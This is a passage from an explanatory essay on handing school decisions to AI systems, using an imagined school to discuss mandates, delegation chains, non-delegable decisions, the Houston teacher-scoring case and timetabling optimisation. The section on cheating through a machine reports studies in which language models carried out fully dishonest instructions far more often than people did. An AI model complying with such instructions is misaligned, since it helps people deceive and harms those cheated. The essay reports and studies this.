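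They propose this as a design and do not report a trial of it. It would still improve on apparent authority, because a service could verify permission instead of trusting a title or an email signature. But the deputy's signature shows only that she gave the permission, not that she understood it or had the authority to give it. The check also takes place between computers, so a mother who reads an attendance letter cannot inspect the token behind it unless the school prints a reference number on the letter and somebody in the office can look it up.

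### When agents pass work to other agents

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) consider longer chains of delegation, in which one agent gives part of its task to another. They argue that delegating involves handing over responsibility and accountability along with the work, and that the amount of authority should depend on the task.

An agent could have standing permission for routine actions that are easy to undo. Where mistakes would be serious, it would get access only when needed and for as long as the task took, with a person's approval where appropriate. Under this approach, drafting an email counts as reversible and sending one as irreversible. At Alder Road, a system with permission to draft attendance letters would need stricter permission to send them.

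Tomašev and colleagues would also make delegation depend on whether somebody can check the result. If an output is too subjective or too costly to verify, the delegator should split the task into parts small enough to check. Anyone can check whether a cover rota puts a free teacher in every room, but a judgement about which teacher the school can best do without is much harder to break into checkable parts.

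An agent that delegates work should hand over only the access the smaller task requires. It may also need separate permission to grant access, since an agent can be good at a job without being a good judge of other agents. If monitoring detects suspicious behaviour, the system should cancel permissions throughout the chain of delegation.

Under the proposal, when A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B checks C's work and sends A a signed report, because A may be unable to observe C. B remains answerable to A for all of the work, including C's. At certain points, which Tomašev and colleagues call "liability firebreaks", an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain of delegation or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. Software has no money, so in practice a vendor or another legal person would have to accept the liability.

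*Intelligent AI Delegation* reports no experiment either. Much of it assumes a market in which agents bid for tasks and build reputations. That is very unlike a school office, but the rules on narrower access and fresh authority would work there without such a market.

### A mandate for arranging cover

Suppose Alder Road decides to do in September what it failed to do the year before. Its mandate for the cover system could look like this:

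| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Given by | The head, under a policy that the governors have approved |
| Named owner | The deputy head, or the business manager when she is away |
| Scope | Choose a free teacher for a lesson whose usual teacher is absent that day, and send the notice |
| Records | Read this week's timetable and today's absences; write only to the cover rota |
| Limits | One cover lesson per teacher per week and at least 30 minutes' notice; otherwise the office decides |
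| Passing work on | Only with the owner's written approval |
| Expiry | The last day of the autumn term |
| Withdrawal | The owner or the head can cancel at any time, and the office then arranges cover by phone |
| Log | A number for each notice, with the records and the rule behind the choice |
| Challenge | The teacher gives the number to the office, which can reassign the lesson |

One Tuesday in October a chemistry teacher phones in sick at 7:40, and the office marks her absent. The system presents its credentials to the timetable database, which confirms that the deputy has not cancelled them and shows who is free. The system picks a colleague who has not covered a lesson that week and sends him notice 114. He has a call with a hospital then, so he phones the office, which gives the lesson to another teacher. At 8:45 a second teacher calls in sick before a 9:00 lesson. The system cannot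 give half an hour's notice, so it leaves that lesson to the office.

If the system requests last year's absence records, the database blocks the request because the mandate does not list them. If a software update added a feature for ranking staff, the same rule would leave it with no records to work on. This protection holds only if the school's own database enforces the list. If the vendor's software enforces it instead, an update could also change the limits.

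The log itself creates a risk, because by December it shows who was absent and how often, which somebody could use to rank staff for redundancy. The school therefore needs a rule about who may read the log and when to delete the names.

### Shared logins, departures and inherited access

A sensible mandate can stop matching what people and AI systems do in practice, and a common cause is a shared login. For example, three people in an office might use the deputy's password to save time, and one of them might connect the AI to the deputy's account. The system can then open everything the deputy can, including staff files, and its actions appear in the log as the deputy's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes agents that impersonate their users in this way, so that outside services cannot detect that an agent is involved. *AI Identity* (2026) traces part of the problem to OAuth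 2.0, which was designed for a person who is present to consent and who delegates to a single application. If an organisation applies it unchanged to agents, they tend either to reuse the person's own token or to get a broad, long-lasting key, which makes it hard to tell who did what.

Both propose tokens that identify the user and the agent separately. The timetable database could then record that the cover system had acted for the deputy. It still would not show which of three people was using the deputy's password, so the school would also need to give each person their own account.

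The owner may also leave. Suppose the deputy takes a job elsewhere at half-term. If the school closes her account, cover may stop working on a Monday morning. If the office keeps the account open to avoid that, the system goes on acting for somebody who no longer works there, and complaints go to an inbox nobody reads. This is easy to miss because OAuth 2.0 was designed to let access continue while the user is away. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that an organisation's written rules, its computer permissions and its people's real influence stop matching because different teams maintain them on different timetables. He suggests that human judgement used to make up for the differences quietly. Shariff has not tested his framework, but the deputy's departure fits his description. Alder Road could attach the mandate to the post instead of the person, and have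 it lapse unless her successor renews it within a week.

Inherited access is harder to spot. If no teacher is free one morning, a school's cover system may ask a supply agency's booking agent for help. If the cover system passes on its own credentials, the agency's software can read the whole school timetable and the list of who is ill. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed technical standard, requires that a second agent never get more permission than the first one had. That alone would not help here, because the same access as the cover system is already too much. Under the stricter rule from Tomašev and colleagues, the booking agent would receive only the subject, the date and the hours.

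As another check, South and colleagues suggest that the second agent reply with a precise list of what it thinks it may read or do, and that the first agent or the user approve the list before work starts. At Alder Road the deputy should probably approve it herself, because the mandate does not let the cover system bring in others.

These precautions cover how people set up and maintain a mandate. They do not address whether an agent keeps to a technically sound mandate, and there is evidence that some agents do not.

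### What developers make public

A school that wants a mandate like this one has to find out whether a product supports it, and public documents often give only part of the answer. Shi and DiFranzo's *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 46 research papers and 17 other public artifacts about AI agents, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each one, a coder recorded which controls a reader could clearly identify.

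| Function | Clearly visible | Partly visible | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool mediation (what the agent can use to act) | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Authority boundaries | 17 | 38 | 8 |
| Checkpoint placement | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 34 |

The standards for "clearly visible" were fairly strict. A general statement that a human was "in the loop" counted as a checkpoint only if the document made clear when the person stepped in and for which actions. Asking the same model to check its own work did not automatically count as independent validation. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery; sending a mistaken letter again, for example, would not correct it. The only clear case of contestability, meaning that an affected person can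 challenge a decision and have it reviewed, came from general design research and not from a document about a working agent.

The audit covers only what is public. A vendor may have good controls that it has never described, and there is little reason for a research paper about planning to discuss complaints. Shi and DiFranzo chose the artifacts for their detail rather than to represent the market, and they report no independent second coding. The "partly visible" column is large because many documents mentioned review or rollback without explaining how it worked. The audit does not show how many products lack a way to undo a mistake, but it suggests that a school will seldom find out from a brochure and should ask the vendor directly.

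The pattern is still a problem for the mandate view. Its defenders promise that a teacher who never consented will have someone to complain to instead, but contestability was the hardest function to find. If only the vendor's engineers could read a mandate's log, the school could trace an action, but the teacher would be no better able to challenge it.

Even a mandate with a working complaints route can authorise something objectionable. Alder Road's governors could adopt such a mandate for the redundancy ranking, with a precise scope, an expiry date, a named owner and an appeal. Some defenders of the view would accept the result as legitimate, however much the staff disliked it. Others would say that nobody in a school is entitled to hand that decision to a machine, but they would need a reason from outside the mandate.

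## The view that some decisions must stay with people

Suppose Alder Road's governors adopt a precise mandate for the redundancy ranking, and every teacher signs a consent form. On this view, the school should still not let an AI choose who is made redundant. The decision is non-delegable, meaning the head can take advice on it but cannot hand it to a machine. People who hold this view seldom object to automated cover notices, but they worry about dismissals, exclusions and other decisions that can change somebody's life.

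Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made the classic case for this view. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's own sentences into questions, and he was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes his conclusion that "there are some acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans". In a passage from his 1976 book that appears in *The Limits of Computation*, he accepts that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some may even be correct. He objects that computers would reach them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

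This view rests on a distinction between deciding and choosing. Just Tech's summary of Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* says that deciding is a computation that somebody can program, while choosing comes from judgement and can take in things such as emotions. The argument does not depend on computers making mistakes, so better software cannot refute it. But Weizenbaum still has to explain why a teacher should mind how the school reached a decision if the decision was right.

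In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) base their argument on risk. They rank AI systems by how much control people give up, from a program whose output changes nothing to one that writes and runs its own code beyond limits set in advance. They call only the last "fully autonomous" and find no clear benefit in building it. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

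Alder Road's software would not count as fully autonomous, because it picks from functions its developers wrote. Mitchell and colleagues prefer such semi-autonomous systems, though they think human judgement remains essential for high-stakes decisions. Their argument is easier to test than Weizenbaum's, but it would weaken if AI systems became more reliable than the people checking them.

Teaching unions have taken a more moderate position. The National Education Association, the largest teachers' union in the United States, adopted a policy statement in 2024 that opposes basing high-stakes decisions on AI analysis alone, which would still allow AI as one source of evidence among several. In a Houston court case over a related issue, the American Federation of Teachers also won a limit on how the district could use a score, rather than a ban on scores.

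### Four reasons

People who want to keep a decision in human hands may have quite different reasons for it. Applied to the March redundancies, they would be:

- Somebody must answer for the decision. In 1972 Weizenbaum feared that once no human is responsible for what a machine says, nobody has any basis for challenging it. A teacher who loses her job should be able to find the person who chose her.
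- The school owes reasons to the person it judges. She needs to know why she is on the list in enough detail to show that the school has made a mistake.
- Rules need discretion at the edges. A rule that counts days of absence treats a teacher who had chemotherapy like one who often stayed at home on Mondays. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar point when they warn that treating everyone the same can disadvantage people who need more help.
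- Some messages matter because a person wrote them. If the school thanks her for twenty years of work, she will want somebody to have meant it.

These reasons lead to different remedies. For example, a school could fully explain a ranking that a machine produced, and a head teacher could take responsibility for a decision that she refuses to explain.

### Houston's secret scores

In 2011 the Houston Independent School District in Texas began rating teachers partly by "value added", an estimate of how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with software called EVAAS. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes how the system worked and how the district used it.

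EVAAS compared the average growth in test scores of a teacher's pupils with the state average for the same grade or course. The software divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, to give an index. In an invented example, if a teacher's pupils improved by 3 points less than average and the standard error was 1.4, her index would be −3 ÷ 1.4, or about −2.1. That would put her in the lowest of five categories, "well below". With a standard error of 1.6, her index would be about −1.9, and she would be one category higher. The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99, although they fall on either side of the −2 cutoff.

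Pupil performance made up half of a teacher's overall appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and 30 per cent in 2014–15. In 2012 the district added low value-added results to its grounds for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, but only 20.3, 24.4 and 25.0 per cent of them left in three school years. The district maintained that it never dismissed anyone on the scores alone, but the court thought the record indicated otherwise. It cited letters telling four teachers that the board had accepted a recommendation to terminate them because of insufficient pupil progress or growth.

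Teachers could not check their scores. SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and withheld them from the district and its staff. The district did not verify the scores or pay anyone else to do so. An expert with far more access than any teacher tried to reproduce them and failed. The district would not promptly correct mistakes even when someone found them, because changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might alter everyone else's results. A teacher would therefore have needed all the other teachers' data to verify her own score.

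The Houston Federation of Teachers and several of its members sued, and in May 2017 Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith allowed their procedural due process claim to go forward. The US Constitution requires public bodies to give people a fair chance to contest the loss of a protected interest, such as a teacher's job during her contract. Smith relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory had destroyed their urine samples. Like the controllers, the teachers could not test the evidence themselves. Smith said the remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the company's trade secrets alone.

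Smith rejected the teachers' other claims, which were that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching, that the standard was too vague and that the system denied them equal protection. He wrote that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". His ruling let the due process claim continue, but the case never reached a final judgment after a trial. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reported that the two sides settled in October 2017. According to AFT's press release, *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss a teacher for as long as that teacher could not independently test or challenge them. It also agreed to set up a panel with staff representatives to discuss appraisal, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. The district had stopped using EVAAS the year before.

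Smith did not require a human decision in Houston, although people sometimes cite the case as a victory for human judgement over algorithms. He said that an employer's wish to quantify performance was not inherently objectionable. If SAS had published its method and data, the district might have been able to keep dismissing teachers by score. The case therefore supports the duty to give reasons much more than keeping the decision with people. It also concerned a statistical model and public employees with constitutional rights, so it is only a guide to what fairness might require at Alder Road.

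### A condolence email at Vanderbilt

In February 2023 a gunman killed three students and injured five other people at Michigan State University. Three days later, the equity, diversity and inclusion office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College in Tennessee emailed the college community about the attack. Two deans and a graduate assistant signed the message. According to 6abc, a line in small print described it as a "paraphrase from OpenAI's ChatGPT AI language model, personal communication".

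The email urged readers to create a safe and inclusive environment. The student newspaper, The Vanderbilt Hustler (2023), reported that the email mentioned Peabody once and referred to "recent Michigan shootings" when there had been only one. A former student, Bethanie Stauffer, saw a "sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about community "because you can't be bothered to reflect on it yourself". A current student said he found it hard to take a message seriously when its sender had not put her own feelings into words.

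One of the deans apologised the next day for "poor judgment". Both then stepped back from their posts while the college reviewed what had happened. The Vanderbilt Hustler reported that, according to the head of the college, the email had not gone through the usual review. Both deans returned to their posts on 11 April.

The complaints were mostly that no person had thought about the message, which better wording would not have fixed. But the reporting draws on only a handful of people, and the email had other faults, including a factual error. One student also said that university statements after such events usually lack substance, whoever writes them. A dean may also send condolences without thinking about them, for example by copying last year's.

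The office got into trouble partly because it admitted using ChatGPT. Without the small print, some readers might have suspected AI use, but few could have proved it, because OpenAI's own detection tool correctly flagged only 26 per cent of AI-written text. An institution that cares mainly about its reputation could therefore conclude that it should hide its use of AI, as Alder Road in effect did with its January letters. Hiding it would leave the original complaint in place and add deception.

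Most school messages do not depend on authorship in this way. A parent loses nothing if software writes the notice that a swimming lesson has moved to Thursday. An attendance letter is a less clear case, because a parent who sees the head's name on it may feel invited to confide in the head.

### Cheating through a machine

Weizenbaum's worry about responsibility has some experimental support. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people behave worse when a machine acts for them in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, so every honest report earned 35 cents. Reporting ten sixes earned 60 cents.

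In their first study, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple machine agent to do it in one of three ways. A second study, with 801 people, let those in the machine groups choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results were very similar:

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest, both studies |
|---|---|
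| Reported each roll themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for every possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The dial let people cheat without saying how. It had seven settings, and only the most accurate one counted as honest, which may exaggerate the drop in honesty. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues measured the amount of over-reporting instead.

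In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. The writers described roughly a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and they did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. About half of the 975 human agents refused when told to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money, whereas three of the four language models complied 98 per cent of the time and the fourth 79 per cent.

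A fourth study replaced the die with a tax on earnings, paid to the Red Cross, and the models again complied more often than people did. Across both tasks, people carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the fully dishonest instructions, while the models carried out about 60 to 95 per cent. An explicit prohibition at the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance most, and general reminders about fairness were less effective.

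The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. The findings about people should stay relevant for longer. At Alder Road, the instruction "plan next year's timetable on a smaller budget" is closer to the dial than to a written rule. The deputy never had to say that colleagues with more sick days should lose their jobs. A member of the office staff might have protested if asked to draw up such a list, but the software did not. Still, the participants were online strangers cheating for a few cents, and a head who is cutting posts is not necessarily being dishonest.

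### Why some people act more fairly through an agent

Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch found a more hopeful pattern in experiments they published in 2018 and 2019. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People made fairer offers when they programmed an agent to play for them than when they dealt with the other player directly. In another experiment, participants programmed self-driving cars to act more cooperatively than the participants did when driving themselves.

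De Melo and his colleagues think that programming an agent makes people plan ahead, so they give less weight to an immediate selfish reward and more to the other side's position. In one experiment, asking people to settle their choices in advance made them fairer even when no agent was involved.

Vagueness could explain part of the difference from Köbis and colleagues' results. Someone who plans each move has to look at what she is asking for, but someone using the profit dial can avoid doing so. Vagueness cannot explain all of the difference, because people who wrote an exact rule for every die roll were still less honest than people who did their own reporting.

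The tasks also differ. In the ultimatum game, the proposer has another player to consider, and a low offer may leave the proposer with nothing. In the die-roll studies, nobody obviously loses when a participant reports a three as a six. There was also little room for improvement in those studies, since 95 per cent of people were honest without a machine. These explanations remain tentative. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, list the effect of delegation on cooperation and honesty as an open research question.

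Both sets of experiments give Alder Road a reason to settle its criteria before anyone runs the software. If the head has to write down whether absence for illness counts, she can hardly claim afterwards that she never considered the question.

### Human judges and human signatures

Critics of this view can point out that people are opaque too. A head who ranks staff from memory may favour the ones she has lunch with, and no teacher can inspect her memory for errors. In *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*, a report on a research workshop, Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026) note that humans can also be considered "black boxes". They suggest asking for transparency where it helps somebody oversee a system or make an informed decision, instead of treating it as good in itself. Mitchell and colleagues concede that mood, hunger and lack of sleep make people inconsistent, but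 add that language models are inconsistent too.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq criticised this view in a 2020 article, *A Right to a Human Decision*. He examined several grounds for such a right, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and found that none justified it in general. He would usually prefer a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". On his approach, a teacher should first ask whether the system is sound and free of unlawful bias, and then whether a person made the decision.

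Huq's argument works well against the assumption that a human decision is automatically fairer or easier to understand, but less well against the demand that somebody answer for the decision. A teacher can ask the head a question that nobody foresaw, and the head can change her mind or discover that she has no good reply. Her stated reasons may not be her real ones, but she has committed herself to them, and the next teacher can hold her to the same standard.

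A more practical objection is that requiring a person to approve a decision may not change it. In Houston, the district argued that the score was only one factor that a hearing officer might or might not consider. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas replied that it "beggars belief" that an officer would, or could, freely disregard the number the district itself used to identify ineffective teachers. The teachers also alleged that supervisors had to adjust their classroom ratings to match the scores. The district denied having such a policy, and the case ended before a trial could settle the matter. If the allegation was true, the supervisors' ratings partly repeated the algorithm's scores and were not independent opinions.

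People often fail to check an AI's proposals even without that kind of pressure, so a rule that "a person must decide" achieves little if the person only signs what the AI proposes. Defenders of the view would need to involve the person earlier. The head could set the criteria and form her own view of the hard cases before she saw any ranking, then hear from the teachers at risk while she could still change the outcome. That would take several days of her time, which would be hard to spare in a school that is already short of money.

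### If the AI is the more accurate judge

If years of evidence showed that an AI was better than head teachers at predicting which posts a school can lose with the least harm to its pupils, the case for discretion would be weakened most. Much of it rests on the belief that a person will notice when a rule does not fit, and in this example the AI is assumed to do that better. Some of the case would remain, because an AI can be right more often overall and still go wrong on unusual cases or on facts missing from its records. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as a good result, and accurate predictions cannot settle whether the governors should protect A-level physics or the teacher who runs the breakfast club.

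The duty to give reasons still applies, but it does not require a person to make the decision. Even a very accurate system makes mistakes, and a teacher who is ranked wrongly needs a way to show it. Giving her the criteria, her data and a chance to respond could meet that need, whether a person or a machine produced the ranking. The Houston settlement left this possibility open.

Someone must also still be responsible for the decision. A school can answer for an AI's decision, as Air Canada had to answer for its chatbot, so the accountable person need not have made the choice herself. But she must understand the decision well enough to defend it and have the power to reverse it. Otherwise the teacher can complain to her but has little chance of getting the decision explained or changed. Weizenbaum would go further and reject the machine's decision even if a person were responsible for it.

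Greater accuracy does not answer the argument about authorship, because nobody at Peabody College was asking for a more accurate condolence. The argument applies to only a small part of what a school does, though. It gives the head a good reason to tell a teacher in person that she is losing her job, and to write the farewell letter herself, but it does not show that the head should have drawn up the ranking.

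Leaving that ranking to people would also do harm if the head is a less accurate judge than the AI. Some teachers would lose jobs they would have kept under the AI's ranking, and some pupils would lose lessons they needed.

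## The view that delegation serves people better

A deputy head who builds a timetable by hand already decides where 60 teachers and 900 pupils will spend every hour of the school week, without their consent. She may be tired and short of time, start from last year's version and forget that a colleague asked to finish early on Fridays. People who hold this view compare the AI with the deputy as she actually works. They think staff and pupils would usually do better with the AI, and that a school that turns it down leaves them worse off.

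The legal scholar Orly Lobel argues in *The Equality Machine* (2022) that people should judge an algorithm against the flawed human decisions it would replace, not against perfection. Crowley-Carbery and West make a similar case for AI in England's schools in *Generation Ready* (2026), blaming the schools' problems on an outdated "analogue model" rather than a lack of effort.

### Different answers to the same file

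Much of the case for delegation is that people's judgements are inconsistent. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish bias, which is error in one direction, as when a head always underrates part-time staff, from noise, which is unwanted variation between judgements that ought to agree. Executives at an insurance company they studied expected two underwriters who priced the same case to differ by about 10 per cent, but the typical difference was 55 per cent.

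If error is measured by its average square, the two kinds add up simply:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose several head teachers score a teacher's request for flexible hours, and the right score is 60 out of 100. Their scores average 60, so they have no bias, but they typically differ from 60 by 10 points, which gives a mean squared error of 100. Software that always scores the request at 66 has a bias of 6 and no noise, so its mean squared error is 36. It does better than the heads even though it never gives the right score. If it always gave 72, its mean squared error would be 144 and the heads would do better.

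Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, argues that algorithms eliminate noise and so prevent unequal treatment. *Using Algorithms in Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2023) compares a system in which the outcome depends on which judge hears a case to a lottery. A teacher's sick leave can similarly depend on how strict the head teacher is.

In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, Sunstein draws on research by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. The strictest judges were strict even with defendants who were not among the riskiest. If they had been strict only with the riskiest, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing only 48.2 per cent as many people. Sunstein thinks judges give too much weight to the current charge.

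These figures come from a simulation on past cases. Researchers can count bail outcomes, but there is no comparable record of whether a school chose the right teacher for redundancy. Mills (2023), in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, accepts most of Sunstein's theory but warns that empirical and technical problems can lead to misuse. The claim about noise applies to fixed formulas, not to language models, which can be as inconsistent as people. Sunstein concedes that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination, and it would then discriminate consistently.

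A school can also reduce noise without AI. *Noise* recommends averaging several independent judgements, and the average of four is half as noisy as a single judgement. In the example above, using four heads would reduce the error from 100 to 25, below the software's 36, but Alder Road has only one head, who is busy.

### Timetabling as an optimisation problem

Software has a clearer advantage in timetabling, because so much of the job is computation. Every lesson needs a time, a teacher and a room, and the timetable must satisfy hard constraints, which are rules it may not break. *A Constraint Programming Approach to Fair High School Course Scheduling* (2024) sets out the obvious ones: no teacher, student or room can be booked twice in the same period.

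Soft constraints are preferences, such as few gaps in a teacher's day. A timetable may break them at a price. Ceschia, Di Gaspero and Schaerf (2022), in *Educational Timetabling*, describe the standard method, which is to minimise a weighted sum of penalties:

total penalty = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here each p counts how often the timetable breaks one preference, and each w states how much a single breach matters.

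The difficulty grows very quickly with the size of the school. If ten lessons can each go in any of 40 weekly periods, there are about 10,000 trillion ways to place them before constraints are applied, and every further lesson multiplies that number by 40. Educational timetabling problems are in general NP-hard, according to *Operational Research* (2023), so no known method will always find the best timetable in a reasonable time as schools grow. Good software can rule out most of the arrangements without checking each one, but for a large school it often can only produce a good timetable that it cannot prove to be the best.

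*Introducing Individuality into Students' High School Timetables* (Krystallidis and Ruiz-Torrubiano, 2024) tested an exact method on data from 18 German schools where pupils choose many of their own courses. After six hours per school, the solver had found solutions for only 10 schools, and none was good enough to use. The schools had managed to produce timetables. When a school's demands cannot all be met, the commercial software that supplied the data leaves some hours unscheduled or reports the conflict, and an administrator decides which hard constraints to soften.

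Exact methods can work well on a smaller problem. Elhüseyni (2026), in *Course timetabling under conflict and lecturer preferences using bi-objective optimization model*, solved the timetable of one university department in Istanbul in under 45 seconds. Compared with the timetable in use, the new one:

- cut timetable conflicts from 60 to 52;
- made lecturers' schedules 26 per cent more compact;
- corrected all 7 cases in which a practical session came before the lecture it depended on.

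Elhüseyni compared the two timetables on goals he chose, and his model left out classrooms, so the old timetable may have had merits he did not count. One of his hard constraints, a single line of the model, keeps a period free for Friday prayer, and that is a decision about what the university owes its staff and students.

### Who sets the weights

Suppose the software offers Alder Road two timetables. Timetable A leaves more gaps in teachers' days, and timetable B splits more of the pupils' lessons badly, for example by putting half of a double science lesson before lunch and half after. The timetable with the lower penalty is chosen.

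| | Timetable A | Timetable B |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in teachers' days | 12 | 4 |
| Badly split pupil lessons | 2 | 6 |
| Total penalty if both faults weigh 1 | 14 | 10 |
| Total penalty if a split lesson weighs 3 | 18 | 22 |

B wins with equal weights, and A wins if a split lesson weighs 3. The two tie at 16 when a split lesson weighs 2. The software does the same computation each time, and whoever sets the weights makes the decision. If the deputy keeps the vendor's default settings, the vendor has chosen between her colleagues' free time and the pupils' lessons without knowing her colleagues or the pupils.

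No calculation can supply the right weight. Ceschia and colleagues point out that many timetabling goals concern people's comfort, which is hard to express as a number, and that different institutions use different weights. A total also doesn't show how the discomfort is spread. All 12 gaps in timetable A could fall on the same part-time teacher, and the score would still be 14. A school that cares about this has to add fairness as a separate goal and decide how much weight to give it.

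Sometimes the weights barely matter. Elhüseyni varied the balance between avoiding conflicts and saving lecturers' days from 0.1 to 0.9 and got the same result every time, because one timetable was best on both counts. A school can check whether the same is true for its own timetable by running the software with several sets of weights before debating them.

Supporters of delegation can use the same example. When the deputy makes the timetable by hand, she also trades teachers' gaps against split lessons, but she does it in her head, and probably differently in June and July. Software makes her write the trade-off down. The Conversable Economist's *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (2025) presents specified reasons for a decision as one benefit of algorithms. Alder Road gets this benefit if it publishes the weights and lets staff and parents dispute them before the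 timetable comes out. It doesn't if the deputy asks a chatbot for "a good timetable" and never learns how it weighed anything.

### Trials of AI and teachers' workload

Most of the trial evidence on time saved in schools concerns lesson planning. In an early trial, reported in the Education Endowment Foundation's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, Roy, Poet and colleagues (2024) studied 259 science teachers in 68 English schools for ten weeks. Teachers who used ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week on preparation, 31 per cent less than the 81.5 minutes spent by teachers who had agreed to avoid generative AI. A panel compared the two groups' resources without knowing which teachers had used ChatGPT, and saw no apparent loss of quality.

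A later trial tested Aila, a planning assistant from Oak National Academy, in the autumn of 2025. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* reports that 464 teachers in 108 schools took part. Those in the Aila group spent about two and a half hours a week on planning, about 49 minutes less than the three hours and 19 minutes spent by the other group, which could use any AI tool except Aila. Their resources were no worse than the other group's. Tes' *Oak’s AI tool cuts planning time but mixed views on effectiveness* (2026) reported that newer teachers were more likely than experienced ones to use Aila to create lesson plans.

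The saving is oddly large for how little the teachers used Aila. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*, they used it for only around 7 per cent of lessons in an average week, and less as the trial went on. Even if Aila had removed all the preparation for those lessons, total preparation time should have fallen by about 7 per cent, not 24, unless those lessons would have taken unusually long to plan. They may have, because Aila is meant for planning from scratch. But the teachers also recorded their own hours and knew which group they were in, which could have inflated the reported saving.

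A trial in Peru found that giving teachers AI training and access saved them no time on any of their core tasks. Lopez, Glave and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility package for Not Faster, But Better*, followed 1,269 teachers in 390 public schools in Lima. One group received a day's training, an AI licence and eight months of light support. They used AI much more than the others and got better at writing prompts and spotting weak AI output, which may matter more to a school than saving a little time.

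Lesson planning is also different from what the system does at Alder Road. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence in Action in Latin America's Schools* (2026) claims that principals in its Peruvian programme are reducing their administrative burdens, but that is the sponsor's own account. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*, a British government department issued 1,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant in late 2024, and 72 per cent of users were satisfied, but the evaluation found no evidence of productivity gains. Sparks (2026), in *How These Schools Doubled Teacher Planning Time*, describes four American schools that used AI tools to help analyse their schedules and doubled teachers' planning time. The schools also introduced co-teaching and expanded courses that earn college credit, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the AI.

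None of these trials tested a system that arranges cover, writes to parents or ranks posts. The teachers in them were also using AI for their own work and could ignore it when it did not help, whereas a colleague who receives an automated cover notice cannot ignore it.

### Would they have said yes?

Alder Road never asked its teachers about automated cover. A supporter could reply that the teachers would have agreed if asked, so the school respects them by going ahead. This is an argument from hypothetical consent. Doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious patient who would almost certainly want the operation and may die if the doctors wait.

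AI might strengthen the argument. A system with a record of every lesson swap a teacher had requested or refused for ten years could perhaps predict her answer better than the deputy can. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a similar tool for medicine in 2014, a "patient preference predictor" that would use data about comparable patients to estimate what a patient who cannot speak would choose. An earlier review had found that relatives predicted patients' choices correctly only about two-thirds of the time.

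The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to arguments of this kind because a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If a teacher would agree to a plan, that is evidence that it suits her, but she has not authorised it. If the system predicts her answer well, the deputy loses little by asking her, and will find out when the prediction is wrong.

The argument is also open to the objections to paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choices for her own good without her agreement. John Stuart Mill described a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, since he does not want to fall into the river. If there is time, and the danger is uncertain, the bystander should warn him and let him choose. The deputy had time to ask her colleagues about cover before term began.

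A predictor that was right about 95 per cent of teachers would still be wrong about roughly three of Alder Road's sixty, and the deputy would not know which three. They would tend to be teachers with unusual circumstances, such as a medical treatment they have never mentioned at work. A system can also correctly predict what is good for a teacher but not what she wants. She might prefer a timetable full of gaps because it lets her collect her son.

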